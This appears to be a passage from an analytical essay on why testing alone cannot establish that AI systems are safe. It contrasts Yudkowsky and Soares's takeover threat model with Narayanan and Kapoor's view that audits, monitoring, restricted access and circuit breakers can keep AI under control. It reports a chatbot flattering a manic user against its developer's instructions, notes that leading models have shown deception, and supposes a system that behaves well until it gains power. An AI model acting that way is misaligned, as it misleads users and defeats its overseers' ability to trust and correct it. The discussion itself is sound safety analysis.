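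A developer who recalculates this estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low may have stopped at a lucky moment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that remains valid no matter when the developer stops. The basic version assumes that the test tasks are drawn from the same mix as the tasks after release, and an extension allows for known differences between the two. Neither covers unforeseen changes in use.

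### What an explanation would add

An explanation can reveal a failure that more tests of the same kind would miss. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs in training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. So the tool was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the illness, which it could not do when no doctor had.

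Another thousand test cases with the same flaw would have made the tool look just as good. Someone who knew how much the tool relied on antibiotics could have predicted the failure without knowing what every weight did. A partial explanation often helps with repairs too, which is why Google's engineers preferred ranking signals whose purpose they knew.

A proof about part of a program can also greatly reduce the testing required. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, consider a program whose failure rate must be below one in a billion. By the rule of three, testing alone would take three billion runs without a failure. If someone proves that the program cannot fail on 99.9% of the inputs it will receive, the failure rate on the rest only has to be below one in a million, and three million runs on those inputs without a failure are enough.

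In Ray and Thakkar's example, a safety monitor returns "safe" whenever a reading is below 50, as 99.43% of readings are. A program that analyses code can prove in one step that the monitor does this, and testers can then concentrate on the remaining readings. The figures depend on knowing how often each input will occur. Ray and Thakkar's software handles only a limited class of programs that calculate with whole numbers, which does not include large neural networks. Researchers studying the inside of networks have so far found mostly experimental evidence about selected behaviours. This evidence can suggest where to test, but it cannot yet replace billions of tests as a proof can.

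### Two views of the danger

A landmine is a simple machine that its makers understand completely, and it is still dangerous. Whether a machine is harmless depends on what it does and what it can affect, and people who agree that AI systems are machines disagree sharply about both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is an AI far more capable than people. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Bhattacharya (2025), *We don't craft AI, we grow it*, is an opinion piece based partly on podcast interviews with them. In it, Soares says that developers "don't get what they trained for" and describes a ChatGPT user with clear signs of mania who believes he has revolutionised physics. In a long conversation, the chatbot tells him he is right, although OpenAI has instructed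 it to stop flattering people.

The rest of the argument is that a much more capable system pursuing aims nobody intended could destroy people without malice, as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper. The flattery example supports the claim that training can produce behaviour the developers tried to prevent. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would have lasting aims of its own, or that people would be unable to stop it.

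Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this does not take a technical breakthrough. They see options besides trusting a model's judgement or having a person approve everything it does. Even without a full explanation of the model, engineers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, give it access only to what its task requires, and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

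"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk. The true risk may be zero, and research could settle whether it is. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and the paper argues that its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

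The limits of testing apply to this argument too. Even if the robot makes a thousand honest trips to the shop, we learn little about what it would do with control of a factory, because that is a different kind of input. A system might behave well only until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect it, and defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, to limit the damage. They worry more about people using AI in ways that increase inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

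Both positions are compatible with AI being mechanical in every respect. Yudkowsky himself blamed vitalism on mistaking ignorance for a fact about nature. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the dispute is over whether capability leads to power and whether power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they think safety depends entirely on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold that power. To decide between these views, we would need to know how much access companies will give these systems, whether good behaviour on small tasks carries over to large ones, and whether people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone.

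### Whether a machine could have a mind

Inferring that a system is mindless because it is a machine requires the premise that nothing that works by physical causes alone can understand or be conscious. Anyone who thinks that human brains work by physical causes alone, and that people are conscious, has to reject this premise. A narrower premise might still be true, such as that consciousness requires living cells or a kind of organisation that present networks lack. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a person could answer questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols without understanding a word. Critics replied that the person and the rules together might understand. Searle himself thought that brains are machines and that they think, so he did not infer mindlessness from being a machine.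 We cannot work out which of these views is right from the fact that a network is mechanical, or from our inability to explain it.
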